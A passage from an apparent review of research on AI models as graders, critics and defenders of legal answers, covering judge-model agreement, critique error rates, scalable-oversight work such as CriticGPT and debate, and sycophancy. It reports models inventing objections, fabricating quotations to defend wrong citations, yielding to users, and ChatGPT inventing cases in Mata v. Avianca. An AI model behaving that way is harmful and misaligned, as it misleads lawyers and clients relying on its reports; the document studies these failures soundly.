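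The main results are below. The measures differ, so a figure in one row cannot be compared with a figure in another.

| Study | What the judge model had | Human standard | Judge model against that standard | Humans against each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXam | reference answer | three experts | passed a replacement test (explained below) | weighted kappa 0.49 |
| Nagl and colleagues | reference answer, general criteria | average of three reviewers, 45 answers | correlation 0.76; pass/fail kappa 0.60 | intraclass correlation 0.63 |
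| Al Zubaer and colleagues, criminal law | sample solution, rubric | research assistants, 71 answers | weighted kappa 0.60 | not reported |
| Al Zubaer and colleagues, public law | sample solution, rubric | instructor, 16 answers | weighted kappa 0.91 | weighted kappa 0.91 |
| Enguehard and colleagues, public contracts | the contract | lawyers, 170 answers | correlation 0.70 | 77% identical ratings |
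| Drozdov and colleagues | rubric | majority of three attorneys, 341 criteria | kappa 0.71 to 0.73 | kappa 0.64 |

### Experts' grades as a standard

The last column of the table weakens the claim that experts' grades are a good standard. Legal experts often disagree about the same answer, so a single expert's grade depends partly on who gave it. A judge model that matches experts "as well as another expert would" may therefore have met a low standard. The LEXam judge, for instance, passed its test against three experts who agreed with one another at a weighted kappa of only 0.49.

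A judge model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how closely human graders agree with each other. The criminal-law kappa of 0.60 could mean that the models graded poorly, or that they came close to the best anyone could do with those scripts. The study has no second set of human grades for those scripts, so we can't tell which.

An average or majority of several experts is a better standard because it evens out one person's slips. But it can make comparisons with humans misleading if researchers score the judge model against the majority and the humans against each other. In the test by Drozdov and colleagues, three attorneys and three judge models marked the same 341 rubric criteria, which came from 45 answers to 15 questions. The judge models agreed with the attorneys' majority on 86.5% to 87.4% of the criteria, while pairs of attorneys agreed with each other on 83.4%. The paper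 concludes that all three models met or exceeded the human baseline.

The two figures measure different things. If pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4% of the criteria, all three must have agreed on about 75%, and one attorney was outvoted on the other 25%. An average attorney therefore sided with the majority about 92% of the time, more often than any judge model did. But the 92% overstates how well the attorneys did, because each attorney's own vote helps form the majority. A fair comparison falls somewhere between the two. The paper also describes the 83.4% inconsistently, as agreement between pairs of attorneys in the note to its results and as agreement with the majority in the main text. If the main text is correct, the models really would be ahead.

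The models' lead also disappears when agreement is measured on whole answers instead of single criteria. GPT-5.4, the judge model the researchers chose, matched the attorneys' majority verdict of overall pass or fail on 86.7% of answers, slightly below the human baseline of 87.9%.

### A test for replacing an expert

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical procedure for deciding whether a model can replace a human rater. The procedure applies the same standard to the model and the human.

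Suppose three lawyers and a judge model each grade 100 answers. The test sets one lawyer aside and compares that lawyer's grades, and the model's, with the grades of the other two. If the lawyer is closer to the other two on 20 answers, the model is closer on 20, and they are equally close on 60, the model has done exactly as well as the lawyer. The test also gives the model an allowance, typically 15 or 20 percentage points, because a model costs much less than an expert. The model beats this lawyer if the data show that it trails by less than the allowance, and 100 answers are enough to show that here. The test then repeats the comparison for each of the other two lawyers. The *winning rate* is the share of lawyers the model beats, and the model passes if that share is at least 0.5.

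The allowance lets a model pass while being somewhat worse than the expert it would replace. Passing is also easier when experts disagree widely, because each expert is then often far from the others. Both caveats apply to the LEXam judge's pass.

Nagl and colleagues ran the test with six judge models. On the human-written answers, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed, each beating three of the five reviewers (a winning rate of 0.60). The other four models failed. These results are uncertain because each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 answers, while the test's designers recommend 50 to 100. GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.95.

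A second version of the test used the grade from the person who wrote the case as the standard. GPT-5.4-mini again had a winning rate of 0.60 on the human-written answers, but zero on the model-written ones. The rate fell for all six judge models, so a quirk of one model or company is an unlikely cause.

Part of the fall may come from the small sample. Each of the 15 model-written answers had three reviews, an average of nine answers per reviewer. Even a judge model exactly as good as the reviewer would usually fail to win on nine answers, because that is too few to rule out that the judge is much worse and did well by luck.

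But measures that do not depend on passing a threshold fell too. The correlation with the human grades was 0.76 on human-written answers and 0.64 on model-written ones. For correctness of the result, it dropped from 0.76 to 0.62. Nagl and colleagues found that the judge and the reviewers differed most over presentation and over results reached by a different route from the reference solution. They also describe two typical faults in the model-written solutions. Some ran to more than 2,000 words with little analysis, and others were well organised but argued from the wrong legal rules. Polished form may have made such faults harder for the judge models to detect, though Nagl and colleagues did not test this.

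The weaker result is the relevant one for anyone using one model to judge another's legal answer, because a model that grades students well may not grade other models well.

### Why a high correlation can hide wrong results

Comparing average grades exposes a judge model that marks everything too high, an error that correlation misses. But even a judge model with a perfect correlation and the right average can pass answers that should fail. Suppose an expert and a judge model grade six scripts on the German scale, where 4 is a pass:

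| Script | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| **Judge model** | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

The judge model's grade is always half the expert's plus three, so the correlation is 1. Both sets of grades average 6, but the expert fails three scripts and the judge model only one. This is because the model's grades bunch towards the middle, which lifts weak scripts over the pass mark. Nagl notes that an earlier study of the 16 public-law scripts found the same compression in model grades.

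Real judge models can also be accurate on average but make large errors on single answers. In BenGER, GPT-5.4-mini's average score differed from the reviewers' average by 0.01 points out of 100, but its score for a typical answer was 10.8 points too high or too low, which is 2.7 points on the German scale. The reviewers differed from each other by even more, with an average gap of 23.9 points between the highest and lowest scores for the same answer. A 10.8-point error hardly matters in a ranking of twelve models over hundreds of cases, but it matters a great deal for a single answer near the pass mark.

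Correlation with reviewers' grades is also weak evidence of legal understanding because a program with no grasp of law can achieve a high one. Nagl and colleagues also scored the answers with METEOR, an old measure that mainly counts the words an answer shares with the reference solution. Its correlation with the reviewers' grades was about 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the judge model. German exam solutions follow a fixed form and cite the same statutes, so good ones tend to share vocabulary. Counting shared words can therefore track the grades, but it would not catch an answer that used all the right words to reach a conclusion the law does not support.

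Drozdov and colleagues also compared how often their judge models wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected criteria, and chose GPT-5.4 because its errors were the most balanced. It accepted 5.6% of the criteria against the attorneys' majority and rejected 7.0% against it, so the errors roughly cancel out in a benchmark score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was stricter, accepting 2.9% against the majority and rejecting 9.7%. Since the attorneys rejected about a third of the criteria, GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted about one in six of those they rejected, and Gemini about one in eleven. GPT-5.4 is a sensible choice for a benchmark, but Gemini would better suit a lawyer who mainly fears a false endorsement, though it would raise more false alarms.

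### Whether the match holds for disputed answers

People seldom ask a model to judge an answer that everyone accepts. Suppose a judge model agrees with experts on all 80 clear answers in a test and on 10 of the 20 disputed ones. Its overall agreement is 90%, but for someone who consults it only about disputes, it will agree with experts half the time.

Benchmarks tend to leave out disputed legal questions. Drozdov and colleagues included a question only if its answer was objective enough for attorneys to agree on, because a strict pass-or-fail rubric needs a right answer. They also checked that their result did not come from easy material. When they removed four questions on which nearly all the verdicts were the same, the judge model's kappa fell only from 0.715 to 0.705. But the remaining questions still had agreed answers, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well a model judges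 contested doctrine. In a Korean study that Nagl lists, the correlation between a judge model and attorneys was about 0.8 in general and 0.7 on the harder questions.

### High marks for failed judgments

The most striking failure comes from the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates have two hours to draft a judgment from a set of facts. They fail if they score below 50 of 100 points or make a fundamental legal error. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the 2025 exam, and the official examining committee graded their judgments. GPT-4o then graded the same judgments using the committee's criteria as a rubric and the correct legal analysis as a reference.

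| Author of the judgment | Committee, total | GPT-4o, total | Committee, use of legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee found all three judgments bad enough to disqualify. Bielik, a small Polish model, dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding and only repeated provisions already quoted in the exam paper. Claude cited articles that do not exist. GPT-4.1 relied on irrelevant decisions and, in the committee's view, invented a problem that was not in the case. The committee gave all three zero for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each 28 out of 30. GPT-4o also ranked Claude above GPT-4.1, the reverse of the committee's order, and scored the best and worst judgments only five points apart, compared with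 the committee's 29.

GPT-4o and the committee differed much less about style. The committee gave the two stronger judgments 7 of 10 points for language, and GPT-4o gave them 8. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments looked convincing at first even to the committee members, who changed their minds on closer reading. GPT-4o's comments mostly went no deeper than that first impression.

Three judgments and one judge model are a very small sample, and GPT-4o is several generations old. Other judge models can give low marks. In *GPBAM*, a benchmark of 81 German public-law cases, the 32 models tested scored between 5 and 76 points. The judge models gave 100 points to the reference solutions and zero to solutions written for a different case and to copies of the facts. These controls show that a judge model can detect an answer to the wrong question, which is much easier than detecting a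 fluent answer that applies the wrong law.

The Polish result shows that a judge model with a rubric and a correct analysis can still miss fundamental errors. One possible remedy is to list in the rubric any errors that mean automatic failure, but Nagl points out that nobody tested whether this would have caught the errors in the Polish judgments.

### The missing minority view

The Thai study *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) examined a dispute that divided the experts. Three certified examiners and 26 judge models graded the same 15 bar-exam essays, using the same question, model solution and official grading regulation.

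On ten of the essays, examiners and models largely agreed. Most of the disagreement was over the five answers to one question, about when a company is bound by its director's actions. Some candidates reached the correct result but relied only on the general rule in section 1023 of the Thai Civil and Commercial Code, without citing section 1023/1, the exception for people who act in good faith, which decides the case. The regulation does not specify how to grade a correct result that omits the decisive provision. Two examiners considered the reasoning good and gave 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third considered it unusable and gave 1 or 2. Candidates need about half the marks to pass, so such an answer would pass under the first reading and fail under the second.

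On these answers, 22 of the 26 judge models gave scores in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. Three scored between the lenient examiners and the strict one. One small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, came close to the strict examiner with an average of 2.33, but not consistently. None reproduced the strict reading, although the regulation allows it. Lenient scoring was common to large and small models from different companies.

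Choosing a judge model the usual way, by its agreement with a panel of experts, would hide this problem, because a model that shares the minority's view would score worse than one that follows the majority. Nagl cites an experiment outside law in which judge models selected by their agreement with a single forced label performed up to 31% worse. Nagl suggests accepting a set of grades as correct where several are defensible.

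Only one examiner in the Thai study held the minority reading, and its clearest examples are three answers to one question. The study therefore shows that the judge models missed this reading, but it doesn't show that they always miss minority views. Still, the strict examiner objected that the answer leaves out the provision that decides the case, which is the kind of objection a critique would contain. A user who asked one of these judge models about the answer would probably receive a comfortable pass and no sign that a qualified examiner would have failed it.

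### A judge model's own ability to answer

According to research that Nagl summarises, judge models without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions they can answer themselves, and their accuracy as judges follows their accuracy in solving the questions. A judge deciding whether a notice period is 30 or 60 days, with no solution to consult, must first work out the period. A model that misreads the clause will approve an answer with the same misreading and object to a correct one.

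This makes an unaided judge model least reliable on the questions where its user most needs help. Drozdov and colleagues tested 13 models, released between February and June 2026, on their research questions. The best model with tools for searching the web and case law answered 42.9% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 8.7% for the best model without them. They did not test models as unaided judges of these questions, but if a model's ability to judge answers depends on its ability to produce them, a model that cannot look anything up would be an unreliable judge here. Giving the judge model access to the sources should help, though even the best model with tools answered most questions incompletely or wrongly.

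A reference answer or a rubric reduces this dependence, because the expert who wrote it has already solved the problem. The better figures in these studies therefore don't apply to an ordinary second opinion, where a person pastes one chatbot's answer into another. That person has neither a reference answer nor a rubric, and someone who could write one would have little need for the second chatbot. The closest evidence to this situation comes from judge models working without expert guidance. Their results range from no correlation, for older models, to 0.80 on one set of American exams.

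Greater ability does not settle every verdict either. Eight of the judge models in the study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues had also sat the exam, graded by examiners who did not know that any candidate was a model. Their exam results did not predict whether they would follow the lenient or the strict reading as judges. Knowing the law helps a judge model see that section 1023/1 is missing, but it does not determine how many points to deduct for the omission when the regulation does not specify.

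## Critique: finding real faults and inventing false ones

A lawyer can learn from a grade roughly how good an answer is, but not which sentence to fix. A critique lists particular faults, which the lawyer can then check. Whether checking them is worthwhile depends on how many of the answer's real faults the critique includes and how many of its objections are to parts of the answer that are sound.

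### Two error rates

A critic's *detection rate* is the share of wrong claims it objects to, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound claims it objects to. Neither rate means much alone, because a critic could detect every fault by objecting to every claim, or avoid all false alarms by never objecting.

Suppose a set of legal answers contains 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong claims and 20% of the sound ones:

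real faults found = 0.80 × 100 = 80

false alarms = 0.20 × 900 = 180

share of objections that are right = 80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 31%

Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 legal claims, 100 of them wrong, and judges 80% of both the wrong and the sound claims correctly. It will object to 80 wrong claims and 180 sound ones, so more than two-thirds of its objections will be mistaken. If 300 of the claims were wrong, 63% of its objections would be right. A critic whose accuracy stays the same is therefore less likely to be right when it objects to answers with fewer errors.

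Reducing false alarms helps more than finding extra faults. If the critic found all 100 faults but still attacked 20% of the sound claims, 36% of its objections would be right. If it still found only 80 but attacked 5% of the sound claims, 64% would be right.

Even the original critic is useful to someone who can check its work. A lawyer who examines all 260 objections finds 80 of the 100 faults after looking at about a quarter of the claims. Of the 740 claims that drew no objection, only 20 (2.7%) are wrong, compared with 10% of all 1,000 claims. A client who cannot check the objections and accepts them all would replace 180 sound claims to remove 80 bad ones.

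### Both rates for legal citations

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, measured both rates for one legal task, deciding whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it. The test used about 2,000 citations from American court opinions and 750 from lawyers' briefs. Verma left some unchanged, and in others replaced the case with an unrelated one or changed only the page number within the right case. The models were given the passage and the text of the cited page, so they did not have to look anything up.

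The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The table gives results for four of the 14 model configurations on court opinions. Its last column applies the arithmetic above, assuming that one citation in ten has the wrong page. The true share in legal practice is unknown.

| Model | Wrong pages detected | Sound citations attacked | Objections that would be right |
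|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 16% |

Of the 14 models, GPT-4o detected the most wrong pages, but mainly because it objected so often. Claude Opus 4.6 missed nearly two-thirds of the wrong pages, but half of its objections would be worth a lawyer's time.

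In about two-thirds of the cases where GPT-5 missed a wrong page number, it invented a justification for the citation. In one example, a brief quoted a decision as holding that courts must analyse statements in context, but the altered page number led to a passage about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something similar, quoting an invented sentence as proof. Where the citing sentence contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page in 92% of the misses, so an ordinary word search would have exposed most of them.

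Verma then told the models to check for quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on the same topic. Detection on court opinions rose by 10 to 28 percentage points, but false alarms rose too, and the paper concludes that the instructions made the models more sceptical overall rather than more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash well, since its false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 36%. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 poorly, because its detection rate rose by 15 points and its false-alarm rate by one point.

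These rates are approximate. Three legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with the test's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

### The argument that checking is easier than answering

Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 takes a few seconds, while finding the two factors of 8,633 takes much longer. Many people expect criticism to work the same way. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

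1. A wrong answer contains at least one particular fault.
2. Finding that fault takes less ability than writing a right answer.
3. Once a critic has pointed to the fault, another reader can confirm it without solving the whole problem.
4. A model can therefore usefully criticise answers that it could not have written, and a person can check the criticism.

In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained models to criticise summaries, and people who read the critiques noticed more flaws in the summaries. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also invented some bugs, though people working with it invented fewer than it did alone.

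*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. It proposes *critique-resilient benchmarking*, a way to test models on problems too hard for people to grade. An answer counts as correct if no critic can produce a specific, confirmed fault in it.

Eight models each wrote one question, with a solution, in each of 44 areas of mathematics. A question stayed in the test only if its solution survived criticism from the other models. Those models then answered the question, and the model that wrote it accepted or objected to each answer. A panel of the remaining models judged each objection. A unanimous verdict stood, and people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided the other cases. The models objected to 618 of 1,819 answers to their questions, and the panels unanimously upheld 566 of those objections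 and rejected 10.

Marro and colleagues later used GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight, as a stand-in for the truth. The share of answers that GPT-5.4 judged correct ranged from 16% to 99% across the eight models, but it agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's verdicts as a critic. GPT-3.5, the weakest, answered only 16% of the questions correctly, yet 95% of its verdicts matched GPT-5.4's. Marro and colleagues take this as evidence that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

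The agreement figures support a weaker conclusion, because they do not separate missed faults from false alarms. The paper also reports an F1 score for each critic, which ignores cases where both verdicts are negative. Without such cases, F1 equals 2A / (1 + A), where A is the agreement rate. For GPT-3.5 this gives 2 × 0.953 / 1.953 = 0.976, the reported score, and the other seven models fit the formula almost as well. So nearly all the agreed verdicts were positive.

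One possible explanation is that the sample contained only objections. In that case, the critics seldom raised false ones, but the figures don't measure how many faults they missed. Another is that nearly all the sampled answers deserved the same verdict, in which case a critic that always gave that verdict would have scored at least as well. Either way, comparing GPT-3.5's 95% as a critic with its 16% as an answerer does not show how much easier criticism is.

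Another of the paper's checks bears on missed faults. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of answers that had survived criticism and found that the two answers contradicted each other in 160 pairs (4%). At least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong, but no critic had established that. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% among the four strongest models. This is encouraging, although two answers with the same mistake would not contradict each other.

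In the research on judge models that Nagl summarises, by contrast, models without a reference answer judged answers well only on questions they could solve. The two findings may be compatible, because deciding whether a whole answer is right can require solving the problem, while confirming one alleged error in one line usually does not.

### From mathematics to law

Critique-resilient benchmarking depends on what Marro and colleagues call a *witness*, a short piece of evidence that proves an error and can be checked without studying the whole answer, such as a counterexample to a mathematical claim. They tested the method only on mathematics and leave open whether it works where correctness is contested, as in ethics or policy analysis. In law, how often such evidence is available depends on the kind of claim.

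Facts of record are the legal claims most like mathematics, because checking them is easier than writing the answer that contains them, provided the critic has access to the record. For example, the first page of a decision proves which court issued it, and anyone can read that page. The exception is the objection that a case does not exist, which no single page can prove.

A critic can show that an interpretation of a decision is wrong by citing a passage that contradicts it. But a critic who objects that the decision never supports a point has to read all of it. Verma's test removed that difficulty by narrowing the question to one page, and strong models still missed many errors. Checking an interpretation takes less legal skill than writing a brief, but it takes careful reading, which the models often failed to do.

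Errors in applying a rule to the facts vary in how easily a critic can prove them. A critic can use a calendar to show that a notice period was miscounted, or compare the answer with the rule to show that it skipped a condition. But when the question is whether a supplier's conduct cured the defect in a notice sent by email, no single line proves the answer wrong. The critic has to weigh the same facts as the answerer did, so criticizing the answer is no easier than producing it.

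When courts disagree about a legal doctrine, citing a contrary decision refutes a claim that the point is settled, but it doesn't show that the answer's position is wrong.

Omissions are hard to detect in every category because there is no sentence to point to. A critic has to know what a complete answer would contain, which is close to being able to write one. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study from outside law, removed premises from chains of reasoning and asked models to find the faults. The models detected 31% of the omissions when given a general instruction. When the prompt listed types of error, they detected 79% but also objected to 20% of the sound chains, almost the same rates as the critic in the example above. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the models then objected to half the sound chains. If one chain in ten had a gap, only 17% of the objections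 made under that prompt would be right. Asking a model "what is missing from this advice?" may therefore produce a list whether or not anything important is missing.

### Objections on request

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found an extreme case of this in business and public health. They asked six models to review statistical claims, some valid and others containing an impossible figure. Every model criticised every claim, including the valid ones. If a critic objects to everything, a reader can learn only from the content of its objections, not from their existence.

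The models' criticism was sometimes excellent. One fabricated claim gave a customer retention rate as between 74.97% and 75.03%, based on a sample of 2,400. A sample of that size would give a range more than 50 times as wide, and all six models identified this flaw in at least 95% of their reviews. Another claim reported a probability lower than its statistical method could produce. The models identified that flaw in 0% to 23% of reviews, though they always found something else to criticise. Not all of this criticism was false, since a valid claim can still have limitations worth mentioning. But a reader who treated any criticism as evidence that a model had found the error would have credited the models with finding errors they had missed.

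The same models were far less critical when Pradhan and Goley placed the claims in a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed and asked for a single estimate. For the five models with visible reasoning, that reasoning included doubts about the impossible retention range in only 12% to 29% of trials, and the models often relied on the range anyway. A model may therefore accept an error in a document it is told to use, even if it would find that error when told to review the document.

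Instructions to check the statistics reduced several models' reliance on the impossible figures, but usually on valid ones too. The results are more mixed than the paper's description of "blanket scepticism" suggests. On a scale where 1 means adopting the source's estimate and 0 means following the others, a checklist of exact tests cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliance by 0.45 for impossible statistics and 0.30 for valid ones. For GPT-5.4, the cuts were 0.22 and 0.04, which is fairly selective. However, the checklist named the errors the researchers had planted, which a real user would not know in advance.

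Guttenbeil (2026), a practising lawyer, describes something similar in *Hallucinated scepticism*, an opinion piece for an Australian legal magazine. Guttenbeil asked chatbots to attack carefully prepared documents, and reports that the "weaknesses" in the first reply are usually points the document already deals with, and sometimes points the reply has just listed as strengths. Guttenbeil suggests that training discourages a model from saying it found nothing wrong, much as it discourages "I don't know". An invented weakness is harder to catch than an invented case, because there is no case name to look up.

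The piece contains no counts, and a document's author is not a neutral judge of objections to it. Guttenbeil treats the chatbots' admissions under pressure as confirmation that they invented the objections, but a model may also withdraw a sound objection if someone pushes hard enough. The recommended three to five rounds of pushback have the same weakness. Other suggestions, such as telling the model that it is allowed to find no fault and requiring it to quote the passage it criticises, are safer because they do not reward persistence. The piece does not measure the effect of either, but a reader can check a quotation against the document.

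Critics invent objections more often on some tasks than on others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), attacks on right answers ranged from about 1% on a reasoning test to 11% on programming problems. Critics in that study endorsed wrong answers more often than they attacked right ones.

Some apparent false alarms are real faults. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) re-examined proofs that models had rejected but human annotators had marked correct. Most of the objections from GPT-5-mini and stronger models identified serious errors that the annotators had overlooked, while smaller models raised many baseless objections. Measured false-alarm rates can therefore overstate how often strong critics invent faults.

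In law, the right label may be uncertain because experts disagree. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested a program that detects when a French court applies a statute without citing it. Human annotators had disagreed with each other on 45 of the program's 66 false matches. Although the program was a classifier rather than a critic, the result suggests that false alarms may cluster on questions where experts dispute the right label.

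### Recognising a bad legal argument

A critic must be able to tell a weak argument from a strong one. *CourtReasoner* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2025) tested this with long legal analyses that models had written about 50 American court cases. The models argued for the winning side, for the losing side, or for the winning side after the researchers had deleted a fact from the case. Lawyers and paralegals rated 292 analyses from 0 to 4 on whether the citations were relevant, whether the analysis stated the conditions of each rule correctly, and whether its conclusions followed. Han and colleagues report that more than 60% of the outputs contained invalid arguments and more than 53% contained irrelevant citations.

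Five models then rated the analyses using the same criteria. The table shows how closely their ratings of argument validity followed human ratings for analyses by GPT-4o Deep Research, an OpenAI research tool. The measure is rank correlation, which compares how two raters order the analyses.

| Evaluating model | Arguing for the side that won | Arguing for the side that lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
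| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Claude's ratings were excellent for losing-side analyses and useless for winning-side ones. The spread of the human ratings probably explains part of the difference. The annotators gave 88% of the winning-side analyses a 3 or a 4 for validity, which left little to rank. They gave 17% of the losing-side analyses a zero, so a model could achieve a high correlation largely by recognising those failures. Claude may have been able to identify failed arguments but not to tell adequate ones from good ones. Several other groups in the study had only 5 to 15 analyses, too few for a stable correlation. All five evaluator models are also now old.

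*LegalScope* (2026) used the same three criteria with newer material from China. Two practising lawyers scored answers by 28 groups of models to ten questions from real cases. The correlation between the judge model's scores and the lawyers' was 0.70 when the study averaged each group's scores, but 0.31 for single answers. On public exam questions, the correlation between group averages was 0.95. As in BenGER, the judge model was better at ranking models than at grading a single answer. The study also found that faulty answers typically cited plausible rules in fluent prose, but relied on a rule that was too broad, left out a condition or added facts. A useful legal critic would have to notice these faults.

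Both studies compare ratings, so they can't detect when a model gives a bad argument a low score but names the wrong reason. Detecting that requires checking each objection separately.

### When experts mark each objection

In the largest study of that kind, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours marking 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models could read the manuscript, supplementary files and code, and could search the web except for the publisher's sites. Each model could make at most five criticisms per paper.

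The scientists assessed papers in their own fields. They decided whether each criticism was correct, rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those with at least some significance. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column below is the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

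| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 outscored the best human by a statistically significant margin, and the other two models scored about the same as the best human.

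Reviewers can score a higher percentage by raising only their strongest points. The best human reviewers had no limit on the number of criticisms and raised about two and a half times as many as GPT-5.2, including about twice as many that met all three standards. GPT-5.2 had the higher share of useful comments, but an author who wanted as many useful comments as possible would have preferred the human. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2 at least equal to the best human in 49% of cases.

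More than 80% of the models' criticisms were correct, far above the 31% in the example at the start. The models' false-alarm rate is unknown because the study did not count the sound claims they left alone. A research manuscript has many real weaknesses, and a reviewer who may choose five targets can avoid doubtful ones. A second model that checks every sentence of a mostly sound legal answer has a much harder task.

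Models and people often noticed different things. A single model made 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer made, about the same share as a second human reviewer (26%). All three models together covered 46%. No human reviewer made about a quarter of the models' criticisms, and 82% of those were correct. But the models repeated one another far more than people did. Two criticisms from different models made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two criticisms from different people.

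Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments from the scientists on the models' weaknesses into 16 types. The most common, with 54 comments, was that a model did not know what a field accepts as normal. In a particle physics paper, GPT-5.2 objected that outsiders could not reproduce the result because the authors had not published certain settings. That was true, but the laboratory, CERN, keeps such material internally and does not expect authors to release it. In law, a model might similarly object that a contract lacks a protection that nobody in that trade asks for. In another 46 comments, the scientists complained of excessive or irrelevant demands.

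A further 37 comments concerned criticisms that something was missing when the paper contained it. Guttenbeil made the same complaint, and here independent experts support it. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted an air pollution study for not correcting a known bias in its data, although the paper described the correction in an equation and several lines of text. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the models losing track of material across long files. Legal files are often long too. A lawyer can check such an objection by searching the document for the supposedly missing point.

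The models were strongest at laborious checking. Scientists praised them for catching statistical mistakes and for comparing a paper's claims with its code, a comparison one scientist admitted he or she rarely had time to make. The nearest legal equivalents are comparing every quotation with its source and every defined term with its definition.

Even specialists found some objections hard to classify. When two scientists assessed the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time but on its significance only 60%. Lawyers in Enguehard and colleagues' contract study showed a similar gap between correctness and relevance.

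Kim and colleagues also built an automatic test from 78 of the papers, in which models mark the criticisms. It measures quality, the share of a model's criticisms that meet all three standards, and coverage, the share of the human reviewers' best criticisms that the model also makes. GPT-5.4 scored 94% on quality but only 27% on coverage, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71% and 39%. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 make up to 15 criticisms instead of five, its coverage rose to 42% and its quality was 95%. It still missed more than half of the human reviewers' best criticisms.

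## Defence: when a model holds its answer and when it gives in

Anyone with a critique of a model's legal answer can paste it back and ask the model to reply. A good defence upholds the answer's sound claims, gives up the wrong ones and points to evidence the reader can check. The defence in the supply-contract example did this by quoting clause 9 on the notice period. If the answer had wrongly said that the contract ended on 10 March, a good reply would have admitted the mistake and recounted the days.

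When a user objects, a model can go wrong by stubbornly repeating a wrong claim without new support, or by dropping a right claim to please the user. Researchers call the second failure *sycophancy*. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) links it to training that rewards the responses people rate highly, because people tend to prefer agreement.

The tone of a reply doesn't reveal whether a model was right to hold its answer or to give in. A model can defend a wrong answer in the same tone as a right one, and it may apologise as readily for an imaginary error as for a real one. Two American court cases show how badly a lawyer can go wrong by relying on such replies.

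### A model vouches for cases it invented

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, turned to ChatGPT for decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses this deadline. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) gives the trial court's findings about what followed in *Mata v. Avianca*.

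ChatGPT first stated that bankruptcy paused the deadline, without citing any decision. When Schwartz typed requests such as "show me more cases", it invented some. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find these cases, and the court ordered copies. Schwartz then asked ChatGPT for the decisions themselves and filed the excerpts it produced, according to his statement in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*.

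The excerpts looked like court decisions but made little sense. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* began as a claim over the death of one man and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cited itself as precedent.

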